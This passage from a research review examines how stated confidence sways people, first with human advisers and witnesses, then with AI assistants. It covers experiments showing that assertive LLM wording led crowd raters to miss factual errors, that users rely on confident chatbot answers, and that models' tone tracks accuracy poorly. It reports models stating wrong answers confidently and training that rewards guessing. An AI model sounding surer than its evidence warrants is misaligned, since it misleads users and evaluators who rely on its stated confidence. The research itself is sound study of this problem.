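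In the third experiment, some of the 39 pairs talked face to face and others exchanged instant messages from separate rooms. Pulford and colleagues expected the messages to work less well, because they remove tone of voice and facial expression, but found no reliable difference. Across both groups, the better-informed partner prevailed in 85% of trials. With so few pairs, they could have missed a moderate difference, but people can clearly convey confidence in plain text.

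Confidence came across partly through timing. Partners with strong evidence suggested an answer first in 73% of trials, and people who answered first more often also persuaded their partners more often (a correlation of about 0.4), even when their evidence was weak. Many conversations in this experiment were very short, with one person naming a shape and the other agreeing. People who scored high on dominance and low on openness were also more persuasive when their evidence was weak, but not when it was strong.

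These experiments varied people's knowledge but did not manipulate how they talked. Confidence was a valid cue by design, so the experiments show the heuristic working under the conditions for which Thomas and McFadyen proposed it. Testing how listeners respond to unwarranted confidence requires raising speakers' confidence without changing their knowledge.

### Choosing the overconfident adviser

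Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, had college students evaluate two fictional financial advisers who judged how likely a series of stocks was to rise in value. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser, and the second and third experiments showed that an adviser's confidence affected how knowledgeable the students thought the adviser was.

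The two advisers in *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) were equally good at picking stocks. They always predicted the same direction and were right in 18 of 24 trials, but the overconfident adviser expressed 15 percentage points more confidence. When the moderate adviser gave a stock a 65% chance of rising, the other gave it 80%.

This makes the students' preference less foolish than it first appears. Suppose the moderate adviser had said 75% every time and the overconfident one 90%. A student comparing them trial by trial would have found the overconfident adviser closer to the truth in the 18 trials where both were right, and the moderate one closer only in the other six. The moderate adviser would still have had the better squared-error score, a measure forecasters use in which 0 is perfect, but only by 0.19 to 0.21. Price and Stone suggest an alternative explanation,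 that students preferred the extreme forecasts because they separated the rising stocks from the falling ones more clearly. Their experiments are good evidence that stated confidence makes people seem more knowledgeable, but weaker evidence that people will forgive a bad record.

### Advice as a market

If listeners reward confidence, people who sell advice have a reason to sound more confident than they are. Competition could in principle counteract this, since customers who can compare advisers might leave those who turn out to be wrong.

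Radzevick and Moore (2011), in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, ran experiments in which advisers tried to sell their advice. Advisers competed with other sellers in one experiment and were each paired with a single customer in another. They were overconfident in both, and overconfidence helped them sell, but competition made them more overconfident. In a third experiment, competition still led to overconfidence when some advisers were better than others.

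Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, a blog repost of a 2009 New Scientist report, describes an experiment by Moore in which volunteers earned cash for guessing people's weight from photographs. In each of eight rounds, they bought advice from one of four other volunteers. Before buying, they could see how confident each adviser was but not which weights the adviser had chosen. The more confident advisers found more buyers from the start, and advisers gave increasingly precise answers as the rounds went on. In later rounds, buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confident advisers more than outweighed this.

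The escalation disappeared when buyers had only one adviser and chose whether to buy. This is probably because a lone adviser only has to sound worth the price, whereas an adviser with three rivals has to sound surer than all of them. An adviser who honestly says "60%" loses the sale to one who says "80%", who may face someone saying "95%" in the next round.

So competition rewarded excessive confidence in these experiments, but it is less clear how far this applies to real markets. Advisers had only eight rounds to build or lose a reputation, and buyers had no reviews, professional bodies or courts to help them. Buyers did see results, though, which many clients of real advisers never do. Van Zant (2021), who studies why advisers might inflate their confidence on purpose, notes that many researchers explain overconfident advice by saying that advice seekers fail to hold advisers accountable.

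### What an exposed error costs

The main evidence on the other side comes from research on witnesses. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, found that an error hurt a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about it. The British Psychological Society describes one of the two experiments, in which participants at first found a confident witness to a car accident more credible than an unconfident one. After participants learned that both witnesses had been wrong about something unrelated to the accident, what they were doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident witness more credible.

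A careful reasoner would judge a confident speaker roughly as follows. Suppose a listener thinks a witness is equally likely to be careful, with 95% of her confident statements correct, or a bluffer, with 60% correct. The listener should expect her next confident statement to be correct with about 78% probability. If she then makes one confident error, the chance that she is careful falls from 50% to 11%, and the expected accuracy of her next confident statement falls to 64%. She would need five correct confident statements in a row to bring the chance that she is careful back above 50%. Had she hedged, the listener would have learned little from the same error, because it would not have been surprising from either kind of witness.

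Sah and colleagues describe a follow-up in which Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun (2008) proposed that people begin with a presumption of calibration. Without other evidence, they assume that a speaker is confident when right and unsure when wrong, which gives confident speakers an advantage. Once they can compare the speaker's confidence with the facts, they drop this assumption and judge the speaker by how well the two match. This account predicts the same behaviour as the confidence heuristic until listeners have evidence of the speaker's accuracy and notice it.

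In the witness experiments, the experimenters pointed out the error, so nobody could miss it. Price and Stone's students also had feedback but still preferred the overconfident adviser. Sah and colleagues suggest that those students had no money at stake in judging accurately, and that 15 extra points of confidence may have been too few for them to notice the exaggeration.

### Whether feedback helps

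Sah and colleagues then varied confidence, accuracy and feedback separately. Participants, nearly all students, estimated people's weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. A fictional adviser, who had supposedly seen a full-body picture, named a ten-pound band for each person and said how confident they were in it. Stated confidence averaged 95% for the confident adviser and 30% for the unsure one. Either adviser could be accurate, always naming the right band, or inaccurate, always missing by two to four bands. Participants could revise their estimates after hearing the advice, and better estimates raised their chance of winning $100.

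In the first study, 184 participants learned the true weight after each of the first five photographs. They rated the accurate adviser as more credible when confident (4.00 on a five-point scale) than when not (3.67). They rated the adviser who was always wrong as less credible when confident (2.23) than when not (2.84).

In the second study, some of the 377 participants received free feedback after every photograph, some received none, and some could buy it. The table shows how far participants moved from their first estimate towards the adviser's, as a share of the distance between the two.

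| Feedback | Confident adviser | Unsure adviser | Gap from confidence | Gap from accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 72% | 63% | 9 points (not significant) | 29 points |
| None | 93% | 60% | 33 points | −2 points (not significant) |
| For sale | 77% | 54% | 23 points | not significant |

The two gaps correspond to *b* and *a* in the formula for judged accuracy, though they measure how much people followed the advice, not how accurate they thought it was. With free feedback, participants responded to accuracy and hardly at all to confidence. Without feedback, they could not respond to accuracy, and confidence made a large difference.

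People were more cautious in their ratings than in their behaviour. Without feedback, they rated the credibility of the confident and accurate adviser at 3.54, compared with 4.41 when feedback had shown that the adviser was right. Yet they moved 89% of the way towards the advice without feedback and 84% with it, which is no real difference. People who say they are sceptical of chatbot answers may follow them just as closely as people who don't.

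The most worrying result came when participants had to pay for feedback. Only 44% of participants bought any. They checked an average of 1.6 photographs out of five when the adviser was unsure, but 0.6 when the adviser was confident, although confidence was unrelated to accuracy in this experiment. Those who never bought feedback moved 83% of the way towards a confident adviser and 42% towards an unsure one. Among buyers, confidence made no difference. Because participants chose whether to buy, this doesn't prove that checking protected them. People who are less impressed by confidence may be more inclined to check.

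Participants may also have checked rarely because feedback wasn't worth its price. It cost one lottery ticket, when a perfect estimate earned two, and it came only after the participant had made a final decision on that photograph, so it could help only with later photographs. But that doesn't explain why people checked confident advisers less.

Hesitant advisers do not always lose credibility, even before anyone checks their accuracy. Palmeira and Heath (2025) found in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* that reflective thinkers see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, in areas that include financial advice and sports. They also found that an adviser whose confidence varies between predictions can seem more expert than one who is consistently more confident. This inference is sensible, because varying confidence suggests that the adviser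 can tell easy questions from hard ones. Research by Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons, summarised in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020), found that people judge confident advisers favourably but do not mind uncertain advice. For example, an adviser who says firmly that a team has a 60% chance of winning expresses uncertainty about the match and still sounds competent.

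### Would an overconfident AI assistant be found out?

These experiments suggest that listeners catch an overconfident adviser when they learn promptly which answers were wrong, connect those errors with the adviser's earlier confidence, and can penalize the adviser for them. Even before any error is discovered, confidence remains a usable cue if sounding sure is harder for people who are unsure, because fewer of them will do it. AI assistants differ from human advisers on each of these points, mostly in ways that make overconfidence harder to catch.

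**Feedback on errors.** Human advisers' errors often go unnoticed too. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* notes that plenty of practice with immediate, unambiguous feedback can make people less overconfident in their own judgments, but that feedback in everyday life is usually spotty, delayed and biased. With an AI assistant, whether an error comes to light depends largely on the question. Someone whose program crashes learns within seconds that the answer was bad, but someone given the wrong title for a dissertation may never find out. Checking also takes time, which people often hoped to save by asking. If users behave like the participants who could buy feedback, they will check the most confident-sounding answers least.

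A patient who has seen the same doctor for ten years has some idea of when that doctor is guessing. Chatbot users may have seen hundreds of past answers, but these cover everything from recipes to tax law, and a good record on one subject is weak evidence of accuracy on another. Developers also replace models often, so a user's experience may be with a model that no longer exists. Researchers can test a single model on thousands of questions with known answers and publish its error rate, which nobody does with a family doctor. But an average error rate doesn't show whether the model's confident answers are more reliable than its hesitant ones, as the confidence heuristic requires.

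A surgeon or a witness who is confidently wrong may be embarrassed, lose clients or face a lawsuit. An AI model has no career to protect. Its developer has a reputation to protect but seldom learns of a single wrong answer, and the user who received it may blame a quirk of the technology and keep using the product. Large or embarrassing errors can still lose a company customers, but that risk can discourage ordinary errors only if users notice them.

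Thomas and McFadyen's proof assumes that speaker and listener have a common interest, which is less certain with a chatbot than it appears. A chatbot earns no commission on a car, so users may be less guarded with it than with a dealer. But developers' tests reward guessing, as Kalai and colleagues point out, while users would often prefer an admission of ignorance.

The effort of sounding sure is probably the greatest difference between human speakers and chatbots. Pulford and colleagues' participants did not have to be honest about their confidence, but those with weak evidence mostly held back and let their partner suggest an answer first. A chatbot answers straight away whether its evidence is strong or weak, so the user always speaks second. Assertive wording is also no harder for a model to produce than hedged wording, and Hosking and colleagues could switch between the two with a hidden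 instruction. A model has to acquire through training the hesitation that makes human confidence informative. How well its wording tracks its correctness is a separate, empirical question.

*Overconfidence in people and LLMs* (Moore, 2026) announced a study that will address part of that question by asking both people and LLMs for a spread of probabilities instead of a single answer, much as participants in the weight experiments spread their estimates over ten-pound bands. A spread narrower than the true one indicates excessive certainty. The study will compare confidence with knowledge, but testing how confidence affects belief needs experiments with readers, only some of whom would get feedback on the model's errors, as in Sah and colleagues' experiments with human advice.

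## Assertive wording and the errors that raters miss

In September 2023, Hosking and colleagues published an experiment on how readers respond to assertive wording from a language model. They knew of no earlier work on this question in the evaluation of models. *Style Over Substance*, published two months earlier, tested how crowdworkers and experts judged answers that GPT-4 had written with deliberate flaws, such as invented names or the grammar mistakes of an English learner. The answers varied in accuracy, grammar and length, but the study did not vary their tone.

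### Hidden instructions and separate crowds

Hosking and colleagues first collected ordinary responses from four models of the time (Falcon 40B, MPT 30B and two sizes of Cohere's Command). The models summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions from specifications, and answered "how to" questions from wikiHow. Human-written reference texts brought the total to 900 texts. One group of crowdworkers scored the quality of these texts, and another marked ten kinds of error in them, including repetition and refusals of reasonable requests.

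The second experiment replaced the reference texts with responses from Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, written in different styles. One hidden instruction told the model to write in "a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", and another to write "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". A third asked for simple words, as if for a child, and a fourth for long words and technical terms. With a baseline that had no style instruction, this gave 1,500 responses, 300 per version. Separate crowds again scored quality and marked errors, this time of seven kinds, and a third crowd rated how assertive and how complex each response was.

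The instructions asked the people marking errors to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But the raters earned 60p for each pair of responses and a median of more than £13 an hour, which means they typically spent less than three minutes on a pair. In that time they had to read the request, which could be a whole news article, read both responses and answer seven questions about each.

### Fewer marks, more errors

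The table compares the share of responses in which the crowd marked a factual error with the share in which the researchers found one in their own checks. Both columns exclude refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Crowd | Researchers | Crowd's rate as a share of the researchers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| None (baseline) | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

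As the wording became more assertive, Hosking and colleagues found more factual errors, but crowd raters marked fewer. The researchers conclude that people trust assertive responses more and are less likely to identify the errors in them.

The same pattern appeared for responses that misreported the request, for example a summary that changed a detail of the article. The crowd marked this fault in 8.5% of hedged responses, 5.0% of baseline ones and 2.6% of assertive ones, while the researchers found it in 14.6%, 15.2% and 19.3%. Lack of knowledge can't explain this, because a rater can spot such an error by comparing the summary with the article. Raters also overlooked repetition in assertive responses, marking it in 1.2% of them, while the researchers found it in 10.5%. Assertiveness had no significant effect on their marks for self-contradiction, irrelevance or bad formatting.

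### How rough the percentages are

The last column of the table divides the number of responses the crowd marked by the number the researchers marked. Summaries of the study often come close to treating this as an error detection rate, but the two groups may not have marked the same responses. Suppose that 125 of 1,000 hedged responses contain a factual error and the crowd marks 71 responses. If every mark is right, the crowd found 57% of the errors. If 35 of the marks fell on correct responses, it found 36 of the 125, or 29%. Such false alarms are quite possible, since in the first experiment the crowd marked factual errors in 8.3% of the human-written reference texts, a higher rate than for any of the four models.

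The researchers' column also rests on very few responses. Their 300 checks for factual errors covered all five versions, about 60 responses each, and the percentages are consistent with 6 errors in 48 hedged responses, 12 in 59 baseline ones and 14 in 57 assertive ones. With so few responses, the actual error rate could plausibly be from 6% to 25% for hedged responses and from 15% to 37% for assertive ones. The crowd's share would then be at least 29% for hedged responses and between 6% and 14% for assertive ones, without allowing for chance in the crowd's own figures. Those two shares still differ, but the baseline share, at 13% to 36%, could match either.

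The way the researchers combined ratings may exaggerate the drop in error detection. In the first experiment, four people judged each text, and the researchers recorded the majority verdict, counting a tie as half. They describe the second experiment's setup as similar. Majority voting makes a low detection rate look even lower. If each of four raters independently has a 55% chance of noticing an error, the vote records about 57% of errors, but if each has a 19% chance, it records only about 9%. The drop from 57% to 9% in the table could therefore reflect a drop from 55% to 19% among individual readers, which is still large but closer to threefold than sixfold.

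The agreement between raters suggests that voting discarded many marks. For factual errors in the first experiment, agreement was 0.64, where 1 is perfect, which implies that two raters disagreed about roughly a quarter of the texts. Each rater must therefore have marked at least one text in eight as factually wrong, yet only 4% to 8% of each system's texts were judged factually wrong by vote. A person reading one chatbot answer alone is more like a single rater than like the vote.

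### What overall scores reward

The first experiment also tested how much errors count when people rate overall quality. Hosking and colleagues used a regression to predict each text's score from the errors the crowd had marked. A factual error lowered the expected score by 0.35 points on the five-point scale, and misreporting the request lowered it by 0.21. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most, by at least 0.95 points.

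They take this as evidence that preference ratings under-represent factual accuracy. This finding does not show whether raters don't care about false statements or don't notice them. A person who gave a high score may have missed a mistake that someone in the other group found. Many of the unmarked texts probably contained errors too, which would shrink the measured effect. The people who marked errors also gave an overall score, and for almost every kind of error, their scores were more closely related to the marks than the scores of people who only rated quality. This suggests that people penalise errors once they have looked for them, although raters who have just marked a response as faulty may also feel that they should score it lower.

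Raters preferred assertive responses mostly in comparison with hedged ones. Average quality was 2.95 for hedged responses, 3.75 for baseline ones and 3.84 for assertive ones. Quality correlated at 0.68 with rated assertiveness and at 0.53 with rated complexity. Hosking and colleagues point out that good responses may seem more assertive. The wording of the question makes this more likely, because it asked how "assertive and persuasive" each response was, under the heading "Persuasiveness", and a response can be persuasive because it is right.

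Complexity had no clear effect on judged accuracy. The crowd marked factual errors in 5.1% of simply worded responses and 4.4% of complex ones, while the researchers found them in 25.0% and 18.6%. In *Navigating biases in human feedback for AI training* (2024), a later account of the study, Hosking concludes that complexity doesn't seem to be a source of bias. The experiment may be too small and too mixed to support that conclusion. Raters also found the simple responses less assertive (3.12 against 3.77) and worse overall (3.25 against 3.86), which could have cancelled any advantage from easier reading.

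Longer responses earned higher quality scores until they became repetitive. Raters marked factual errors more often in both short and long responses than in medium-length ones. As the researchers expected, long responses contain more claims that could be wrong, but this doesn't explain why raters marked more errors in short ones. Raters may have judged short responses poor and then suspected their facts as well.

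### Llama 2 and Command

The study is often cited for suggesting that RLHF makes models sound more assertive than their quality warrants. The evidence comes from comparing two models. Raters found Llama 2 13B more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same quality score. Meta had trained Llama 2 with on-policy RLHF, in which the model keeps producing new responses during training and a reward model scores them. Cohere had fine-tuned Command on preference scores without this process. Hosking's 2024 account more simply describes Command as not trained with RLHF, but according to the original study, both models had learned from people's preferences.

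Llama 2 13B and Command 52B come from different companies and differ in much more than this one step. Command was four times the size of Llama 2, and each company used its own training data. Llama 2 ran with its standard hidden prompt, which told it to be helpful, respectful and honest and to avoid harmful content, while Command used an undisclosed Cohere template. Raters found irrelevant material in about 20% of Llama 2's responses and 3% of Command's. Command, which came out as the humble model, was made by Cohere, where Blunsom and Bartolo worked and Hosking had been an intern.

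The suggestion may still be right, but Hosking and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and propose a comparison that starts from equivalent models. Their data support a more modest conclusion, that quality and assertiveness can vary separately, because Command 52B achieved similar scores with a less assertive tone.

### Whether tone caused the missed errors

A model given a different instruction writes a different answer, so the design can't support the common summary that people miss more errors in assertive text whatever its content. When the researchers asked Command 52B how to make sloe gin, the baseline response was a recipe with cinnamon and cloves. The assertive response was a shorter recipe that involved simmering the berries with sugar and water. The hedged response began with a disclaimer that the model didn't know much about sloe gin and then explained how ordinary gin is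 made, so it gave no quantity of sloes that could be wrong.

Hosking and colleagues noticed that hedged responses tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, which may be why they contained fewer errors. This could also help explain why the crowd caught a larger share of those errors. With less than three minutes for a pair, a rater can check a short response with two claims more thoroughly than a long one with ten. Raters would then miss more errors in assertive responses even if tone didn't influence them.

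Excluding refusals created another difference between the groups. The hedged instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, so the main comparison left out far more hedged responses than baseline ones. The remaining hedged responses may have been to requests that the models could answer more easily. The researchers report that including refusals does not change their conclusions much, but refusals are hard to mark for factual errors.

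The researchers' own checks are also a weak point, because they knew the hypothesis and could see the tone of each response. Hosking says their vested interest in the study made them check carefully, but it could also have made them search assertive responses harder. Even careful readers often disagree about errors. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people marked 176 and 154 errors in the same set of longer summaries, and their overlap scored only 0.34 on the more generous of two measures, where 1 would mean identical marks.

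However, the crowd's figures don't depend on these checks. If the actual error rate had been 20% in every version, the crowd's marks would still amount to 36% of the errors in hedged responses, 21% in baseline ones and 11% in assertive ones. Biased checking therefore can't explain the whole pattern, because it doesn't account for the crowd marking fewer responses as the tone became more assertive.

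Raters may have marked hedged responses as inaccurate because the responses were poor in other ways. As an attention check, the first experiment included some responses written for a different request. Raters nearly always gave these lower overall scores, but they also marked them as less factual, although the instructions told them to judge facts separately. A dull or unhelpful response can apparently attract undeserved factual complaints. Hedged responses scored 0.8 points lower on quality than baseline ones, and the crowd called 14.6% of them irrelevant, against 6.3% at baseline. Some of the 7.1% in the table may therefore reflect annoyance with the responses, which would make it look as if raters checked the hedged group more carefully than they did.

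The assertiveness ratings give another reason to doubt that assertive wording alone kept raters from seeing errors. The hedged instruction lowered rated assertiveness from 3.58 to 2.83, but the assertive instruction raised it only to 3.73, so the assertive responses sounded much like the models' ordinary ones. Complex responses were rated even more assertive, at 3.77, yet the crowd marked factual errors in 4.4% of them, twice the rate for assertive responses. If perceived assertiveness alone hid errors, the two rates should be similar. This gap is about six responses in each 300, so it may be chance, but the same is true of the gap between assertive and baseline responses.

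The experiment supports the claim that raters marked fewer errors when models were told to sound sure, although the responses probably contained at least as many. It does not show how much of this came from the tone and how much from changes in what the models wrote. The combined effect may be what matters to a developer who tells a model to sound authoritative, but it is a poor basis for predicting what would happen if an editor removed the word "probably" from an otherwise identical answer.

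### What later work adds

As of 2026, nobody seems to have published a rerun of the experiment with newer models or a re-analysis of its data. A re-analysis would take little work, because Hosking and colleagues released their code and data. An analyst could compare the crowd's verdict with theirs on each of the 300 responses they checked for factual errors, which would separate the errors the crowd caught from false alarms. The detection rates would still be rough, because there were only about 32 errors across the three versions that differ in assertiveness.

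The closest thing to a replication used a different kind of text, AI explanations of moral judgements. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) edited only the words that signal certainty, such as "might" or "definitely", and showed 800 people one explanation each. Readers reported an error in 50.4% of the hedged explanations, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones, while their agreement and trust hardly changed. These averages appear to include explanations without planted flaws, since they are close to the average over all explanations (48%) and well below the average over flawed ones (58%). Part of the ten-point drop between hedged and confident explanations may therefore come from fewer false alarms.

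This is good evidence that wording alone can make people report fewer errors, at least in moral reasoning, and it removes the main objection to the 2023 design. It also suggests a smaller effect, since error reports fell by about a fifth from hedged to confident wording, while the factual errors marked by the crowd in the earlier study fell by more than two thirds. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but one would expect a larger drop in the earlier study if its hidden instructions changed the content as well as the tone.

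Later work also suggests that raters can learn little about what a model knows from its tone. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024), survey respondents noticed the differences between explanations that models wrote at low, medium and high assertiveness, but the correlation between the measured assertiveness of the text and the model's internal certainty was only 0.064.

Raters also miss errors for reasons other than tone. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that on long factual responses, AI annotators with claim-checking tools agreed with the correct verdicts more often than human annotators did. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) treated dense answers with many references as better, whether or not the references were credible, and the density led them to miss factual errors. In the 2023 experiment,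 even the baseline responses, which were produced with no instruction to sound sure, contained about five times as many factual errors as the crowd marked.

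## How far readers rely on confidently worded AI answers

Unlike raters who hunt for errors in AI text, most chatbot users have a question, get an answer, and must decide whether to use it or check it first. Researchers call using the answer "reliance" and measure it by what people do. Confident wording does harm when readers rely on it and it is a poor guide to whether the answer is right. Experiments can show how much readers rely on the wording, and checks of the models' answers can show how well it predicts accuracy.

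### Rely on it or look it up

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, measured reliance with a trivia game. An AI agent called Marvin answered questions about the capitals of countries, and players either relied on the answer or chose to look it up later. The researchers picked the hardest questions from an online quiz site so that players would have little knowledge of their own to use. In the first version, players saw only the opening words of Marvin's reply, not the answer. These were phrases that chatbots often produced in 2023, such as "I'm certain it's" or "Perhaps it's".

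Twenty-five people each judged 106 questions. They relied on nearly 90% of Marvin's replies with assertive openings, such as "I'm certain", and nearly 90% of its plain replies, such as "The answer is", but looked up about 90% of the hedged ones. Assertive wording therefore didn't increase reliance over plain statements, although reliance was already so high that there was little room for an increase. Most of the effect of tone in this game came from hedges reducing reliance. This matters for chatbots because they usually answer in plain statements.

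Players were split on whether to rely on moderate phrases such as "I believe it's". In a follow-up, *Rel-A.I.*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested whether the meaning of such phrases depends on the speaker. Fifty Americans played with two agents that answered the same 30 geography questions. One agent mixed assertive phrases with moderate ones, and the other mixed moderate phrases with hedges. Players relied on 95.2% of the assertive replies and 9.6% of the hedged ones. They relied on the moderate phrases 52.4% of the time when the usually assertive agent used them and 57.4% when the usually hesitant one did. (The paper's text gives 49% and 54%, with the same gap.) The difference reached 20 points for "I'm pretty sure it's", which is less confident than usual for the assertive agent but more confident than usual for the hesitant one. Players also rated the assertive agent as more competent,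 at 3.35 out of 5 against 2.45, although they never saw either agent's answers.

Reliance also varied by subject. Another 50 people relied on assertive replies to college maths questions 90.1% of the time and to law questions 83.3% of the time, compared with 14.6% and 7.3% for hedged replies. Zhou and colleagues suggest that reliance was higher for maths because people still think of computers as good at calculation. Friendly greetings such as "I'm happy to help!" raised reliance by less than two points on average. The abstract gives a much larger figure, that people rely 30% more on models they see as competent, but this is a correlation across participants who formed different impressions of the same agent.

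### The same game in four languages

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, extended the game to French, German and Japanese. For each language they recruited 45 people who also spoke English, and each person judged 30 replies in English and 30 in the other language. Comparing the same person's choices in two languages controls for how trusting that person is by nature. They also measured how often GPT-4o's answers on a large multiple-choice exam were wrong when it used assertive phrases.

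| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers' reliance on assertive phrases | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o's error rate when it used them | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| The two rates multiplied | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

Readers relied on assertive phrases more than on hedges in English, French, German and Japanese. They treated hedges much the same in the first three languages, but in Japanese they relied more on every kind of confidence phrase, including hedges. Hedging is more of a routine courtesy in Japanese. GPT-4o hedged 59% of the Japanese answers in which it expressed any level of confidence, so Japanese readers have good reason to see less doubt in "I think".

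Rathi and colleagues call the product in the bottom row the overreliance risk. It estimates how often an assertive answer is wrong and the reader relies on it. The estimate assumes that readers rely on wrong answers as readily as on right ones, which is reasonable for questions nobody can answer unaided. But it doesn't account for how often the model is assertive, which was 42% of the time in English, 53% in German and at most 41% in Japanese. Multiplying by those shares gives about 3% for English, 5% for German and no more than 5% for Japanese, so Japanese no longer leads. In 71% of its English answers, GPT-4o also left out the confidence phrase the researchers had requested, and they excluded those answers. Some were presumably statements with no confidence phrase at all, which readers trust at least as much as assertive ones.

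Readers relied on 66% of assertive English phrases in this study, compared with about 90% and 95% in the two earlier games. The gap could be because these participants were bilingual or because the phrases differed (the assertive set included "It must be"). The effect has the same direction in all three studies, but its size varies, so no single percentage holds for all readers and phrases.

### When readers see the whole answer

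The trivia game isolates wording by hiding everything else, which also exaggerates its importance. Real users see the answer, the reasons and often some links, and can check other sources. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) kept these conditions. In an experiment with a preregistered analysis, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, using any source they liked. Most of them saw real replies from Microsoft's Copilot, four right and four wrong. One group saw the replies unhedged. Two other groups saw the same replies, except that a randomly chosen half opened with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems like").

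| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| Some first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Some impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI at all | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Only the first-person hedges made a statistically significant difference to these averages. They lowered agreement by six points, whereas assertive and hedged replies in the trivia games differed by about 80. The two measures aren't equivalent, because people without the AI gave the same answer as the AI 58% of the time. Still, the contrast suggests that wording matters far less when readers have other things to judge an answer by, so the trivia games probably show the largest effect a confidence phrase can have.

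The gain in accuracy seems to have come from hedges prompting people to look elsewhere. Because the hedges were placed at random, they gave no information about which replies were wrong, and a reader who simply marked down every hedged reply would have rejected good and bad ones alike. People in the first-person group reported searching the internet for 34% of hedged replies and 23% of unhedged ones, and the people who had no AI, nearly all of whom searched, did best. An exploratory analysis by Kim and colleagues traces the gain to less reliance on the wrong replies. A hedge can therefore be useful as a prompt to check even when it gives no information about whether the reply is wrong, provided that checking is easy and the reader does it.

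### What overconfidence costs a reader who follows it

Whether it is a mistake to follow the wording depends on how well the wording matches the answer's accuracy. Zhou and colleagues varied this in later versions of the Marvin game. Players now saw the full answer and learned after each of 50 rounds whether they had decided well. They earned a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing for looking up the answer themselves. Half the answers were wrong, so a player who always relied on them would score zero. Each version had 25 new players.

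In the version where Marvin was assertive whenever he was right and hedged whenever he was wrong, players made the correct decision 97% of the time. The researchers dropped the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to exclude people who weren't trying, which raises this figure a little. In another version, five of the 15 assertive answers in the first 20 rounds were wrong. Players relied on those five 73% of the time, and 76% of their decisions in these rounds were correct, compared with the 75% they would have scored by always doing what the wording suggested.

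For the remaining 30 rounds, Marvin's wording was perfectly reliable again, but players made the right decision only 86% of the time. A group that had instead seen five correct answers worded as hedges recovered to 98%. Unwarranted confidence thus led players to wrong decisions both when they believed it and later, when they distrusted wording that had become reliable. Players made these mistakes even though they got feedback after every answer.

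### Does the wording of real models track the truth?

The same researchers put 284 four-option exam questions to nine models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic in 2023. The models seldom expressed confidence or doubt unless prompted to. When they were prompted, 53% of their assertive answers were correct, compared with 32% of their hedged ones. Assertive wording was some guide to accuracy, but a reader who relied on every assertive answer would have been right only slightly more than half the time, far below the 97% that players earned with Marvin.

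Later models differ in whether their assertive wording signals accuracy. In tests by Rathi and colleagues, GPT-4o was wrong in 11% of its assertive English answers and 19% of all its English answers, so its assertive answers were more likely to be right. The larger Llama 3.1 model was wrong in 36% of its assertive answers and 33% overall, so its assertive answers were no more reliable than its answers in general. These comparisons are rough because the overall rates come from a separate run of the exam that didn't ask for confidence phrases.

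A model may word an answer too firmly because it is sure of something false, or because it states an answer firmly despite having little certainty in it. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* examines the second failure. GPT-4 judged whether political statements were true, explained each verdict and scored its own uncertainty. The study adjusted these scores against known answers, then compared them with the assertiveness of the explanations, as rated by another model trained for the study on human judgements. It measured the match with a rank correlation, which is 1 when ordering the verdicts by certainty and by assertiveness gives the same result, and 0 when the two orders are unrelated.

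The near-zero correlation mentioned earlier (0.064) comes from the explanations that survey respondents rated. GPT-4o had rewritten two thirds of these to sound more or less assertive, which weakens any link between tone and the model's certainty. On the original explanations the correlation was about 0.3, which is still weak but better reflects how models write when nobody has altered the tone. Both correlations compare assertiveness with the model's certainty, so neither measures how often assertive explanations were correct.

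### Hedges on right and wrong answers

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, measured correctness without asking the models to express doubt. They put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, wording each question both clearly and with a key detail missing. For example, one clear question asked which tribe Geronimo was a chief of, and the vague version asked only "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models requested clarification or declined in about a third of the vague cases and answered the rest. The models got 39.1% of the clear questions wrong and 52.0% of the vague ones.

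The models gave 75.3% of their wrong answers without a hedge, ranging from 61% for Gemma 4 to 83% for Nemotron 3 Super. They hedged more when they were wrong (24.7% of answers) than when they were right (11.1%), but they hedged wrong guesses at vague questions about as often as wrong answers to clear ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged answers.

Sadi and colleagues sum this up with an AUROC of 0.56, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance. This is the AUC from earlier applied to wording, so it measures the chance that a random wrong answer sounds less certain than a random right one, with ties counting as half. Going by the hedging rates alone, only the wrong answer would be hedged in about 22 of 100 such pairs, and only the right answer in about 8. The other 70 would be ties, which gives (22 + 35) / 100 = 0.57. The reported 0.56 also uses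 a third, assertive category of wording.

Those pairs show that hedging is a reasonable cue to a wrong answer, though it rarely appears. When the two answers differ in hedging, the more hedged one is wrong in 22 cases out of 30, a cue validity of about 0.72.

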